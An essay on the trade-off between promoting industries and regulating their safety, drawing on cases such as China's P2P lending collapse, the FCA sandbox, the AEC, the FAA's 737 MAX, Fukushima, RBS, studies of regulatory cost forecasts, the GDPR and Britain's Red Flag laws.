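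One of China's biggest peer-to-peer lending sites, Ezubao, opened in 2014, and the authorities shut it in late 2015. A former executive told state media that about 95 per cent of the investments it advertised were fake. Some 900,000 people lost more than $8 billion, according to FinTech Futures' *China culls almost 6,000 P2P lenders in industry crackdown*. Fraud was already a crime in China, but nobody had to inspect a site before it took people's money or check that the money went where the site claimed.

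The regulator published draft rules weeks after the closure and final ones in August 2016. Platforms could only introduce lenders to borrowers. They could not pool investors' money or guarantee returns, they had to keep customers' funds at a bank, and they could arrange loans of no more than 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) for any one person. Ezubao was a focusing event, but it probably hurried the rules more than it caused them, because the July guidelines had come first.

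Many platforms had grown by doing what the rules now banned, and the regulator gave them a year to change. According to Asia Financial (2020), officials still tolerated trial and error and encouraged innovation during the clean-up, but they gradually became less tolerant. Sun (2020), a reporter for the Chinese technology site TMTPost, sees the December 2017 cap on lending fees as the turning point. In January 2019 officials announced that they would focus on closing platforms, and about 1,200 shut in the next ten months.

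That November the government gave the remaining lenders two years to become small loan companies, and up to two more years to those with the largest long-term loans, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's once-booming lending industry must close within two years, government notice says*. Peer-to-peer lending ended sooner than that, as China Banking News counted 29 platforms in June 2020, three at the start of November and none by the middle of that month.

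In August 2020 the head of the banking regulator said that investors were still owed more than 800 billion yuan. By February 2021 the police had recovered about a tenth of that, according to Caixin's *Chinese Police Snatch Back 80 Billion Yuan From Disgraced P2P Platforms* (2021). The early lack of rules caused only part of the loss, because investors also fled sound platforms once the closures began.

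The growth argument was partly right about these lenders. Huang credits them with bringing finance to people and small firms that had little access to it, and a strict licence in 2012 would have kept many platforms out. But after a few years of far more credit, Chinese borrowers lost the whole market. In the United States, the securities regulator made platforms register the investments they sold from 2008 onwards. The US industry was a tenth the size of China's when China's was at its peak, but it is still operating.

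### What separates a trial from an exemption

| | British sandbox | Chinese peer-to-peer lending before August 2016 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who could take part | Firms the FCA had chosen | Anyone who set up a company and a website |
| Number of customers | Strict limit for each test | No limit |
| Length | Usually three to six months | Open-ended |
| If the firm failed | Exit plan, and usually the ombudsman and compensation scheme | Police search for the money |
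| What officials could see | Regular contact and a final report | Little, with no responsible agency until July 2015 |

The limit on customers mainly reduces the possible loss. It also gives officials time to notice a problem, because a firm with a few hundred customers cannot cause losses on Ezubao's scale. Compensation protects those customers and, like liability, gives the firm a reason to be careful. The US bureau's 2018 proposal would have weakened that reason by ruling out private lawsuits. Allen points out that officials would also have learned less from exempting a whole trade association than from working with one firm.

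Each British test had an end date, so a firm that did nothing lost its relaxed terms. In China the lenders could carry on until the government stopped them, and by then stopping them meant freezing the savings of millions of people. The government ended its permissive phase after a huge fraud and then closed the industry.

The limits that make a sandbox safe also keep its contribution to growth small. Between 2016 and its 2025–26 work programme, the FCA accepted 195 firms into its sandbox, according to FF News' *Support for Innovative Products and New Firms*. A government that wants faster growth from the scheme will be tempted to raise the customer limits or lengthen the tests, and either change would make the trial more like an exemption.

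## Telling the safety regulator to promote the industry

The FCA opened its sandbox partly to keep Britain ahead in fintech, although its main job is to protect customers and markets. A dual mandate legally requires one agency to both promote an industry and regulate its safety. A postponement affects one rule and a sandbox affects a few firms, but a dual mandate can affect every decision an agency makes. Its influence is also harder to trace, because an official who approves a doubtful design does not have to mention growth.

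Legislators have had decent reasons for giving one agency both jobs. When a technology is new, most of the people who understand it well enough to regulate it are busy developing it. Congressional staff who considered splitting the American nuclear agency in the 1950s advised against it, mainly because they thought a purely regulatory body would struggle to recruit. A regulator that answers only for accidents may also refuse too much, since it isn't blamed for power stations that never get built.

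### How the duty to promote affects daily work

Companies waiting for a licence know what each month of delay costs them, and they complain to the agency and to the politicians who set its budget, while the future victims of an accident don't complain because they don't know who they are. In the late 1960s, one critic in the electricity industry compared American nuclear licensing to the Spanish Inquisition. Because the licensing agency's task included building up the nuclear industry, it had to take such remarks seriously.

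Promotion is also easier to measure than safety, because politicians can count reactors, drilling leases and start-ups but not the accidents an inspector prevented. From 2003 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, ran a programme that treated airlines as its customers. It stopped calling them customers in 2009, after inspectors told Congress that a supervisor had let Southwest Airlines fly planes with overdue safety checks.

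Agencies that are short of staff, or want to avoid delaying applications, leave some of the checking to the firms they regulate. This is often sensible, because a firm knows its own product best, but it works only if officials have the time and skill to test the firm's claims.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to encourage private nuclear power and to protect the public from its hazards. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946* (Walker, 2000), by the official historian of the AEC's successor, attributes the rush to develop nuclear power mostly to competitiveness. Forecasters saw no immediate need for nuclear electricity, but officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would develop it first.

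In January 1956 a group of power companies applied to build a fast breeder, an advanced type of reactor, within thirty miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's outside safety advisers reported they had too little information to be sure it could run there without endangering the public. While the AEC was still considering the permit, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress he would attend the ground-breaking ceremony. The AEC refused to give Michigan's governor the advisers' report, and in August it granted a conditional permit by three votes to one. Commissioner Harold Vance admitted that the AEC would ordinarily have wanted reasonable assurance of safety first, but said waiting "might delay a very important program". In 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant in the reactor and part of the core melted, though nobody was hurt.

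Congress had made modest reforms in 1957, requiring the AEC to publish its advisers' reports on reactor applications and hold public hearings. It attached the reforms to the Price-Anderson Act, which the industry badly wanted.

The AEC next failed on emergency cooling. By the late 1960s companies were ordering reactors so large that the buildings around them might not hold if the core melted. Safety therefore depended on cooling systems that nobody had tested at that scale, yet the AEC moved money from this research to breeder reactors. In late 1970 and early 1971, engineers in Idaho drained the water from a small model core through a simulated break and turned on the emergency supply. About 90 per cent of the emergency water escaped through the break without reaching the core.

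The model was nine inches long, compared with twelve feet for a real core, so the result was far from conclusive. But the AEC tried to keep it from the public and from the congressional committee that oversaw the agency. Walker explains that officials feared it would delay licences and lose them President Nixon's support for the breeder reactor. When a larger test reactor ran with nuclear fuel in 1978, the fuel stayed cooler than engineers had predicted. The AEC's confidence may have been justified, but it could not have known that in 1971.

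In its report on the bill that abolished the AEC, *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), the Senate Committee on Government Operations described the split as a response to criticism of a "basic conflict" between regulating nuclear power and promoting it. The oil crisis made the bill urgent, and Nixon wanted an agency that could license plants faster, so the growth argument helped to create a separate safety regulator. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opened on 19 January 1975, according to Wellock and Boyle's *Atomic Fission* (2025). Another agency took over research and promotion.

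### The Federal Aviation Administration

An act of 1958 also told the FAA both to promote aviation and to regulate its safety. In May 1996 a fire in the cargo hold of ValuJet Flight 592 brought the plane down in Florida and killed all 110 people on board. Accident investigators had recommended smoke detectors and extinguishers for such holds in 1988, after an earlier fire. The FAA decided in 1993 that they were not worth the cost, and did not require them until 1998.

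Critics blamed the dual mandate, as Flying's *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA's Original 'Dual Mandate'?* recounts, and Congress amended it that October. According to the notes to the statute on the legal website CustomsMobile, the FAA had been required to regulate in the way that best promoted aviation's "development and safety", and Congress removed the reference to development. It also cut "promoting" from the duty of "promoting, encouraging, and developing" civil aviation, but kept the other two verbs. A new clause made safety and security the highest priorities. Mary Schiavo, the transport department's inspector general until that summer, later pointed to a note accompanying the bill in which lawmakers said they did not intend to change how the FAA worked.

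Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 because Airbus was winning orders with a more fuel-efficient plane. Boeing wanted airlines to be able to switch to the new model without training their pilots in a simulator. The larger engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor. Boeing employees did much of the certification work for the FAA. During development Boeing made the software much more powerful, but the FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to know did not learn of the change, and they agreed to leave the software out of the manual.

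Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. After the first, FAA analysts estimated that the unrepaired software could cause as many as fifteen more fatal accidents over the fleet's lifetime. The agency warned pilots but let the planes fly while Boeing worked on a repair.

House investigators later found a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 per cent of respondents who did this certification work reported undue pressure. The FAA had delegated work to manufacturers for decades and could not have hired enough engineers to check every part. Officials failed by losing track of a system that could crash the plane. In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the company employees who act for it and set penalties for managers who interfere with them. Neither provision concerned the wording of the FAA's duties, which Congress had already changed more than twenty years before.

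### The Minerals Management Service

The pressure on America's offshore drilling regulator to promote the industry came from the revenue that drilling brought the government. The Interior Department created the Minerals Management Service in 1982 to lease areas of seabed, collect the government's share of the proceeds and oversee safety on the rigs. In *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian*, Brian, who spoke for a group that monitors government, told Congress that the department had set up the agency because its predecessor had neglected royalties. Brian argued that the new agency neglected both royalties and safety inspections.

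In April 2010 a blowout on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed eleven workers and spilled oil for 87 days. A presidential commission found that the agency had always had a "built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" (Safety+Health, *Blame to go around*). The commission's co-chairman, Bob Graham, said that the conflict had "consistently led to revenue trumping safety" (ENR, *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*). He also said that the department lacked the expertise to enforce its own rules (KUNC, *Oil spill commission regulators were outmatched*, 2011).

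The agency's conflicting duties only partly explain that lack of expertise. Its funding stayed flat through two decades of dramatic growth in deepwater drilling, according to a summary of the commission's findings by ARCUS, a consortium of Arctic researchers. A separate safety office with the same budget would also have struggled to keep up.

By October 2011 the department had divided leasing, safety and revenue collection among three offices. The commission's leaders had objected to an earlier stage of this plan because the divisions still reported to the same senior official. Carrigan notes in *Reform in Real Time* that people who proposed reorganising the agency before the spill had wanted to combine its functions, and that before BP had capped the well, politicians were again looking for ways to encourage drilling. Congress never passed a statute establishing the new structure, so it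 rests largely on orders that a later secretary could rewrite.

### Japan's nuclear regulator

Japan placed its Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency inside the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power to reduce the country's dependence on imported oil. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. About 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

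The parliamentary inquiry had to use its legal powers to obtain the agency's papers. They showed that officials had told the plant operators they did not need to plan for a total loss of power, then asked the operators to write the justification for this, according to the National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012). Officials had also known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all its electricity, but they did not order the operator, Tokyo Electric Power, to act. The company opposed new rules because they would interrupt operations and weaken its position in lawsuits.

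The inquiry called this regulatory capture, meaning that the regulator had come to serve the firms it regulated. It partly blamed the regulator's place inside the ministry and its lack of expertise. A second safety body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, was outside the ministry but accepted the same decisions.

In September 2012 Japan replaced both bodies with an independent regulator, which wrote stricter standards and made operators meet them before restarting their reactors. The Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026), a follow-up inquiry ten years after the accident, distinguishes two styles of regulation, either of which an independent agency could still adopt. In the "homework" style, officials set tasks and treat a plant as safe once its operator has completed them. In the second, they set an objective, such as protecting residents in an accident, and let the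 operator decide how to meet it.

### British finance before 2008

Under a 2000 act, Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) had to protect consumers and maintain confidence in markets, and in doing so to "have regard" to Britain's competitive position. This was a much weaker instruction than the AEC's, and Parliament never told the FSA to promote the City of London. The FSA was also outside the Treasury, so it already had the kind of separation that reformers wanted for nuclear power and offshore drilling.

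In October 2008 the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) collapsed, and the government put in £45.5 billion to save it. Ministers sold the last of the shares in 2025, at a loss of about £10 billion, which is small compared with the cost of the recession. *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011), by the Financial Services Authority (FSA), examined the regulator's own part in the collapse. The FSA had an interest in blaming politicians, but two outside experts reviewed the report, and some of the evidence in it dates from before the crisis.

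In May 2005 the chancellor, Gordon Brown, promised "not just a light touch but a limited touch". The same week Prime Minister Tony Blair suggested in a speech that heavy-handed supervision was holding back business. The FSA's chairman, Callum McCarthy, wrote to reassure Blair, pointing out that only six people supervised HSBC, one of the world's largest banks, and that American regulators used many times more on banks of similar size. The FSA's board saw the letter and did not object.

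The team for RBS was about the same size. The FSA relied heavily on assurances from banks' managers and did not see it as a supervisor's job to question a bank's strategy. It also offered well-run firms a "regulatory dividend", which could mean fewer inspections or lower capital requirements. RBS earned one in 2006 and another in 2007, the year it led the disastrous takeover of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO. RBS went ahead after receiving, in the FSA's words, "two lever arch folders and a CD" of information from ABN AMRO. The FSA did not have to approve the deal.

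The board's agendas are further evidence of the FSA's priorities. Between January 2006 and July 2007, one of the 61 major topics it discussed concerned the financial soundness of banks. Most of the others concerned the treatment of customers, after a series of mis-selling scandals had embarrassed the regulator. According to the BBC's *Abdication at the Royal Bank*, the FSA found in 2003 that its rules on banks' cash reserves were inadequate, but decided in 2004 not to make reform a priority.

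Competitiveness explains only part of this. The international capital rules, which the FSA had not written alone, let RBS operate with a core capital ratio of about 2 per cent as measured by later standards, which call for at least 9.5 per cent at a bank like RBS. Regulators everywhere believed that financial innovation had made the system safer. American supervisors, who had much larger teams, shared this belief, and Citigroup still needed $45 billion of public capital. A less timid FSA would probably have made the same mistake about capital.

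The argument had a clearer effect on the number of supervisors and on what the FSA thought it could propose. The FSA concluded that any plan for tougher supervision before mid-2007 would almost certainly have brought complaints that it would damage London. That is a guess, but McCarthy's letter makes it believable. By the end of 2011 the RBS team had grown from six people to 23, according to City AM's *RBS REPORT*.

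### Removing the provision and bringing it back

In 2011 the Treasury said excessive concern for competitiveness was one reason supervision had failed. Parliament abolished the FSA and divided its work between the FCA, which supervises conduct, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, which supervises the soundness of banks and insurers. The new law dropped the reference to competitiveness. Parliament restored it in a stronger form ten years later, after placing a separate duty on regulators outside finance.

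| In force from | Regulators | Duty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2001 | FSA | Have regard to Britain's competitive position |
| 2013 | FCA and PRA | Have regard to sustainable growth, with no mention of competitiveness |
| 2017 | About 50 regulators outside finance | Have regard to the desirability of promoting economic growth |
| 2023 | FCA and PRA | Advance competitiveness and growth as a secondary objective |
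| 2024 | Energy, water and communications regulators | Join the duty of 2017 |

A regulator that must "have regard to" growth has to consider it but may then decide against it. A secondary growth objective requires the FCA and PRA to promote growth as far as reasonably possible, in ways that also advance their main objectives, and to report on what they have done. Supporters argue that this openness is an improvement on the private reassurances of 2005, and that ranking growth below the main objectives protects safety. The ranking settles direct conflicts, but most decisions involve uncertain risks, and officials who must report on growth have a reason to judge a doubtful risk acceptable.

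The PRA has already used the objective to justify a postponement. In January 2025 it delayed the last of the international capital rules agreed after the crisis by a year, to January 2027, citing competitiveness and growth, and uncertainty over when the United States would adopt its own version. The argument had some merit. British banks compete with American ones for the same trading business, and a year's delay carried little risk because the PRA expected the rules to raise banks' main capital requirements by less than 1 per cent on average. But the delay also made the date of a British safety rule depend partly on American decisions.

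### The growth duty on other regulators

The 2017 growth duty covers bodies whose main work is preventing harm, such as the Health and Safety Executive, which polices workplaces, and the Environment Agency. In its guidance, the government tells them to weigh growth alongside their protective duties but does not excuse firms that break the law. The National Audit Office could not determine whether the duty had affected growth, so there was little evidence for extending it in 2024. There is equally little evidence that it has harmed safety. The 2026 bill would still strengthen the duty.

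Ministers can influence a regulator faster by replacing its leaders than by rewriting its duties, and a replacement may influence other regulators too. In January 2025, after pressing regulators to do more for growth, ministers replaced the chairman of the Competition and Markets Authority, which polices mergers and monopolies, with a former head of Amazon's British business.

### Whether splitting the agency works

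Aviation is the best evidence against blaming the dual mandate for every failure. The FAA was legally required to promote aviation from 1958 to 1996, and in that time the rate of fatal accidents on American airlines fell by well over 90 percent. Jet engines, radar and better training account for much of the improvement. The industry also had strong reasons to prevent crashes, which become public within minutes and frighten customers away. From 1975, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, was fully independent of the transport department and could embarrass the FAA in public, as it did over ValuJet. Banks and nuclear plants can build up large hidden risks for years before anything happens, so a complacent regulator is corrected less often.

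Splitting an agency doesn't immediately change its staff's outlook. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's regulators and many of their habits. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found that the old promotional attitude still influenced the NRC's work. France built most of its nuclear plants under a safety service inside the industry ministry and did not make that regulator independent until 2006. It has had no accident on the scale of Fukushima, though one country's good record could be partly due to luck.

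Others complain that separating regulation from promotion made the NRC too cautious, because an agency with no stake in nuclear energy sees only the risks. Since 1978 it has authorised only a few new reactors that went on to produce commercial power. The critics are right that its process is expensive. NuScale, a company developing small reactors, spent more than $500 million preparing its design for NRC approval. These costs are a heavier burden on new designs, including ones that might be safer than the old.

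Orders for reactors collapsed in the 1970s mainly because demand for electricity slowed and construction costs and interest rates rose. Licensing had also begun to slow before the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was split. Walker reports that a construction permit took about a year in 1965 and more than 18 months by 1970, because the AEC's caseload had grown by about 600 per cent and its regulatory staff by only about 50 per cent. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2012, and they opened about seven years late at more than twice the planned cost, mostly because of construction problems. NuScale got NRC approval but lost its first customers in 2023, when the expected price of the power rose.

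Congress nevertheless accepted part of the criticism. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement to say that licensing should be efficient and should not unnecessarily limit nuclear energy. In May 2025 President Trump went further with Executive Order 14300, which blamed the NRC for ignoring the domestic and geopolitical harm caused by its caution. The order set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors, told the commission to reconsider its assumption that even small doses of radiation carry some risk, and called for staff cuts, though not necessarily in new reactor licensing. The next month Trump dismissed one of the five commissioners.

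The NRC still doesn't build or fund reactors, so Congress and the president have not recreated the AEC. A deadline can shorten a poorly managed review, but it can also force a decision before the safety questions are answered, which was the AEC's mistake at Lake Erie. During a lapse in federal funding, the NRC posted a notice that listed critical health and safety functions and the tasks in Executive Order 14300 among the work that would continue.

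## How the economic predictions turned out

Executive Order 14300 is based on the assumption that slow nuclear licensing costs the country more than its safety benefits are worth. Henry Ford II made a similar assumption about safety equipment in 1971, and engineers later calculated what airbags actually cost. For most rules, nobody checks the predictions afterwards. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999) pointed out in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* that American agencies had no legal duty to compare their forecasts with the outcomes and might embarrass themselves if they did. Independent economists have therefore done most of the checking, mainly on environmental and workplace rules.

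### Predicted cost divided by realised cost

Economists often divide a rule's predicted cost by its actual cost to measure how accurate the forecast was. A ratio of 1 means the forecast was right, 2 means the rule cost half as much as predicted, and 0.5 means it cost twice as much.

Vinyl chloride, a gas used to make PVC plastic, can cause liver cancer. In 1974 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, limited workers' exposure to one part per million. A consultant had called that limit infeasible, and the most credible forecast put the total cost at $1 billion. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment later found that companies had spent between $228 million and $278 million, so the forecast was 3.6 to 4.4 times the actual cost. Compliance cost less than forecast partly because, within a year of the rule, a company introduced a process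 that made the plastic more efficiently and reduced exposure to the gas.

The other figures in this table also come from Harrington and colleagues' case studies.

| Rule | Predicted cost | Realised cost | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vinyl chloride at work, 1974 | $1 billion | $228–278 million | 3.6–4.4 |
| Coke ovens at three steel firms, 1976 | $91 million | $5–7 million | 13–18 |
| Cotton dust in textile mills, 1978 | $280 million a year | $83 million a year | 3.4 |
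| Low-emission cars in California, regulator's 1990 forecast | $170 a car | $83 a car | 2.0 |
| Low-emission cars in California, industry's forecast | $788 a car | $83 a car | 9.5 |
| Monitoring of industrial waste water in Ontario, 1988 | C$43.6 million | C$50.9 million | 0.9 |

The highest ratio in the table is also the most misleading, because the steel firms spent so little on their coke ovens largely by not fully complying. A forecast of a rule's total cost can be too high because each unit of protection cost less than expected or because people got less protection. The realised cost in California also warrants caution because it comes from the regulator's own survey.

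### How often the forecasts were wrong

Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000) compared the forecast and realised costs of 28 rules, counting a forecast as accurate if it came within 25 per cent of the realised cost. Regulators overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated it for three. For OSHA and EPA rules, though, they overestimated the cost per unit about as often as they underestimated it. Much of the error in total costs came from misjudging how much pollution or exposure a rule would remove, so the forecasts of benefits were often too high as well.

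Many of the errors in estimates of unit cost arose because people later found cheaper methods. When American officials first estimated the cost of phasing out CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, nobody could make one of the main substitutes commercially. Within about five years, most new American cars used it in their air conditioners. Officials also expected a limit on one farm chemical to force the destruction of at least 17,000 cattle, but farmers adapted and only three cows had to be destroyed.

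Harrington and colleagues also attribute overestimated costs to the way agencies work. Officials often soften a rule at the last minute without revising the estimate. They sometimes forecast the highest plausible cost, because an estimate that is too low could lose them a court case. Companies protest estimates that are too low, but almost nobody objects to ones that are too high.

Some of this evidence supports postponing rules. If industry protests delay a rule for two years, firms have two more years to find cheaper methods, which makes the original warning look more mistaken than it was. But an announced deadline gives firms the same time, and the airbag rule showed that a suspension may not.

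Later reviews point the same way, but less strongly.

| Review | Rules compared | Forecast too high | Forecast too low |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harrington and colleagues, 2000 | 28 | 14 | 3 |
| White House budget office, 2005 | 40 | 16 | 12 |
| British study by MacLeod and colleagues, 2006 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Morgenstern, 2018 | 8 | 6 | 2 |

The rows are not independent, because the budget office took nine of its cases from Harrington and colleagues. *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (Morgenstern 2018) draws most of its overestimates from energy standards for household appliances, and the underlying study attributed all the unforeseen progress in appliance design to those standards. One of its two underestimates was very large, because EPA had expected cellulosic ethanol, a fuel made from grasses and farm waste, to become available in quantity, and it did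 not. At their peak in 2013, the prices of the credits that fuel companies needed implied costs up to 1,400 per cent above EPA's forecast, a ratio of forecast to implied cost of about 0.07. Speculation probably inflated those prices.

The newest of these reviews, *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021), covers 28 studies of 13 EPA rules. In ten of the 13 cases, firms complied differently from what EPA had expected. For example, EPA expected car makers to buy expensive equipment to capture paint fumes, but they mostly changed their paint instead. The reviewers could tell whether EPA had overestimated or underestimated total cost for so few rules that they declined to say whether its forecasts generally run high or low.

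Simpson (2011), in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?*, further weakens the case that they do by showing that the ratio of forecast to actual cost can average above 1 even when forecasts are unbiased. Suppose officials forecast a cost of 100, and the true cost is equally likely to be 50 or 150. The forecast is right on average, but the ratios are 2 and 0.67, which average 1.33. Counting the overestimates can also mislead. If nine rules each cost 80 and a tenth costs 280, a forecast of 100 for each is right on average, though nine of the ten are too high. Simpson tested 18 pairs of forecast and actual costs and could not rule out that the forecasts were unbiased, but with so few pairs he might have missed a moderate bias.

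Simpson describes a 1997 comparison by Hart Hodges in which cost forecasts drawn mainly from industry were more than double the later cost in 11 of 12 cases. Companies have an obvious reason to exaggerate, but they can also overestimate in good faith, because working out the cheapest way to comply is a waste of money until the rule is final.

All these figures cover what firms spend on compliance, but not managers' attention, the investments firms abandon or the products they never develop. Harrington and colleagues cite models of the whole American economy in which the full cost to society was 30 to 50 per cent higher than direct spending. Nobody has been able to test such models against actual outcomes.

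### Whether firms moved away

Instead of asking founders about their plans, economists who study pollution rules have looked at where the factories, jobs and exports went.

The first major review, *Environmental Regulation and the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing* (Jaffe, Peterson and colleagues, 1995), found effects on trade and factory location that were small, statistically insignificant or dependent on the method used. *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (Dechezleprêtre and Sato, 2017), which had much better data on individual plants, found short-run losses of trade, jobs and productivity, mostly in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy. These losses were small compared with general trends in production. Most firms spend little on compliance. In 2005 it took about 0.4 per cent of turnover in American manufacturing as a whole and about 1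 per cent in paper, steel and oil refining.

National averages can miss losses in particular places. Under the American Clean Air Act, counties with dirty air face stricter rules than counties with clean air, so researchers can compare the two. Greenstone, List and Syverson report in *The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing* that the stricter rules reduced productivity by about 2.6 per cent at polluting plants that survived. In an earlier study, Greenstone estimated that counties under stricter rules lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries between 1972 and 1987, relative to the others. This is not a national loss, because a plant that moved from a stricter county to a cleaner one is counted twice, as a loss in the first and a gain in the second. But the people who lost those jobs did not necessarily get the new ones. Reed Walker found in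 2013 that the average worker in a newly regulated industry lost earnings worth about a fifth of a year's pay, and that workers who left their employer bore nearly all of this loss.

Europe has tested the claim on a larger scale. In 2005 the EU began requiring power stations and large factories to hold a tradable permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emitted. The system covers only plants above a certain size, so researchers compared them with similar plants just below that size. According to the OECD's *The European Union Emissions Trading System and its economic and environmental impacts*, the permits reduced emissions by about 10 per cent between 2005 and 2012. They had no significant effect on jobs or profits, and regulated firms' revenue rose by 7 to 18 per cent. The researchers warn that permits cost only about €10 a tonne in those years. Governments also gave many permits away,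 and power companies could probably raise their prices as if they had paid for them. A much higher carbon price might have a different effect.

In 1995, the business economist Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship* that well-designed strict rules can prompt innovations that more than pay for the cost of complying. Critics asked why firms would need a rule to make them save money. One answer is that each firm may wait for a rival to test a new technology first, in which case a rule forcing them all to act benefits every firm.

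The evidence supports only half of Porter's claim. Dechezleprêtre and Sato find that strict rules lead firms to invent cleaner technology, but that the gains do not seem large enough to cover the cost. A later review by Dechezleprêtre, Kozluk and colleagues, *Do environmental and economic performance go together?*, found that they generally do among individual firms, but well-managed firms may be better at both. Abiri extends Porter's argument to AI, saying that environmental standards created the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD. Tesla did earn a great deal by selling emission credits to other car makers, but BYD also benefited from large Chinese subsidies for electric cars. Software companies may also find it easier to relocate than companies with heavy factories.

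### Rules that reduced innovation

The best-known evidence that a safety rule can suppress new products concerns medicines. Since 1962, American law has required companies to prove that a new drug is effective as well as safe. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman calculated that companies had introduced about 40 new drugs a year in the decade before the law and about 16 a year afterwards. He used the earlier pattern to predict how many they would have introduced without the law, and attributed nearly all of the drop to it. He judged that the law had harmed patients on balance, by as much as a 5 to 10 per cent tax on their drugs would have.

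New drug introductions had already begun to fall before 1962, however, and the thalidomide disaster had made doctors and companies more cautious everywhere. To account for this, a 1978 study by Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which did not yet require the same proof. During the 1960s the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. They concluded that the 1962 law had roughly doubled the cost of developing a new drug, which is a large effect but smaller than Peltzman claimed.

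Peltzman's view that the law had kept few useless drugs off the market has held up less well. The same law made the FDA re-examine older medicines, and by 1984 the agency had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Many had been on sale for decades without the market driving them out. Critics who made the growth argument were right that the rule delayed and prevented some good drugs, but probably wrong that patients would have been better off without it. Part of the delay was also unrelated to the standard of proof, since review times fell sharply after 1992, when Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers.

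The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, shows a similar cost in software. In the first version of their study, in 2018, Jia, Jin and Wagman estimated that the number of venture deals in Europe fell by about 18 per cent relative to the United States, and the average amount raised per deal by about 40 per cent. These figures cover only the first months, and the comparison is imperfect because American companies with European customers had to comply too.

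Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. About a third of the apps disappeared after the GDPR took effect, and the number of new ones fell by half. Many of the lost apps had few users, and some may have disappeared because they collected data they should not have had. The drop in new apps matters more, because nobody can predict which apps will succeed, and fewer new apps mean fewer successful ones. Using a model of demand, the researchers estimated that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the value they got from apps. They did not estimate the value of the privacy people gained, and because Google's store is worldwide, they had no unaffected group of apps for comparison.

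Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that websites used about 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers in the week after the GDPR took effect. Smaller suppliers lost the most, so the market became more concentrated, though the effect faded within months.

Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen measured a different kind of loss in France, where many labour rules begin to apply when a firm has 50 employees. Firms just below that size were less likely to innovate, and they responded less when demand for their products grew, because hiring more people would have brought extra obligations. The economists estimate that the rules reduce innovation across the French economy by between 5 and 6 per cent, almost entirely by discouraging small improvements. Most of these obligations, such as consulting a works council, are not safety rules, but a safety rule that took effect at a set firm size would give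 firms the same reason to stay small.

### Britain's Red Flag laws

People who warn against early regulation often cite a British law of 1865. In the usual account, Britain lost the car industry because of the thirty years of restrictions that followed. The law limited steam vehicles to four miles an hour on country roads and two in towns. Each needed a crew of three, one of whom had to walk at least sixty yards ahead with a red flag. Parliament had in mind traction engines of up to fourteen tons, which frightened horses and had been involved in fatal accidents. Railway companies and the horse-carriage trade, which feared competition, also wanted strict limits. Parliament dropped the flag in 1878 but kept the walker until 1896, when it exempted light vehicles and raised the limit to 14 miles an hour.

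For that to be true, British engineers must have been able to build cars that people would have bought, the law must have been what stopped them, and the loss must have lasted. The dates cast doubt on the first condition. Karl Benz patented his petrol car in Germany in 1886, so the law could have held back cars of that kind for only about ten years. Steam coaches ran in Britain in the 1830s, but high road tolls and competition from the railways had put them out of business long before 1865. The law may still have discouraged experiments that would have produced a British car sooner, since engineers have little reason to build a fast vehicle that cannot legally be driven fast. To show this, historians would need evidence of projects that inventors or investors gave up because of the law.

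The claim that the Locomotive Acts cost Britain its car industry goes well beyond the evidence. The laws probably delayed British car making by some years, and by the 1890s they were bad rules, because they treated a one-ton carriage like a fourteen-ton engine. But in 1913 Britain made about 34,000 motor vehicles, more than Germany, the home of Benz. France made about 45,000 and the United States about 485,000. The American lead came from mass production and a far larger market.

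### Driverless cars and the cost of waiting

In the American version of this argument, supporters of looser rules for driverless cars said that each year of delay would lead to more deaths. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2017. That September the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have let each car maker sell up to 100,000 driverless vehicles a year that did not meet existing federal standards, up from 2,500. It would also have preempted state rules on the vehicles' design and performance. A similar bill stalled in the Senate the next year, after several Democrats objected that it did too little for safety and left victims too little access to the courts.

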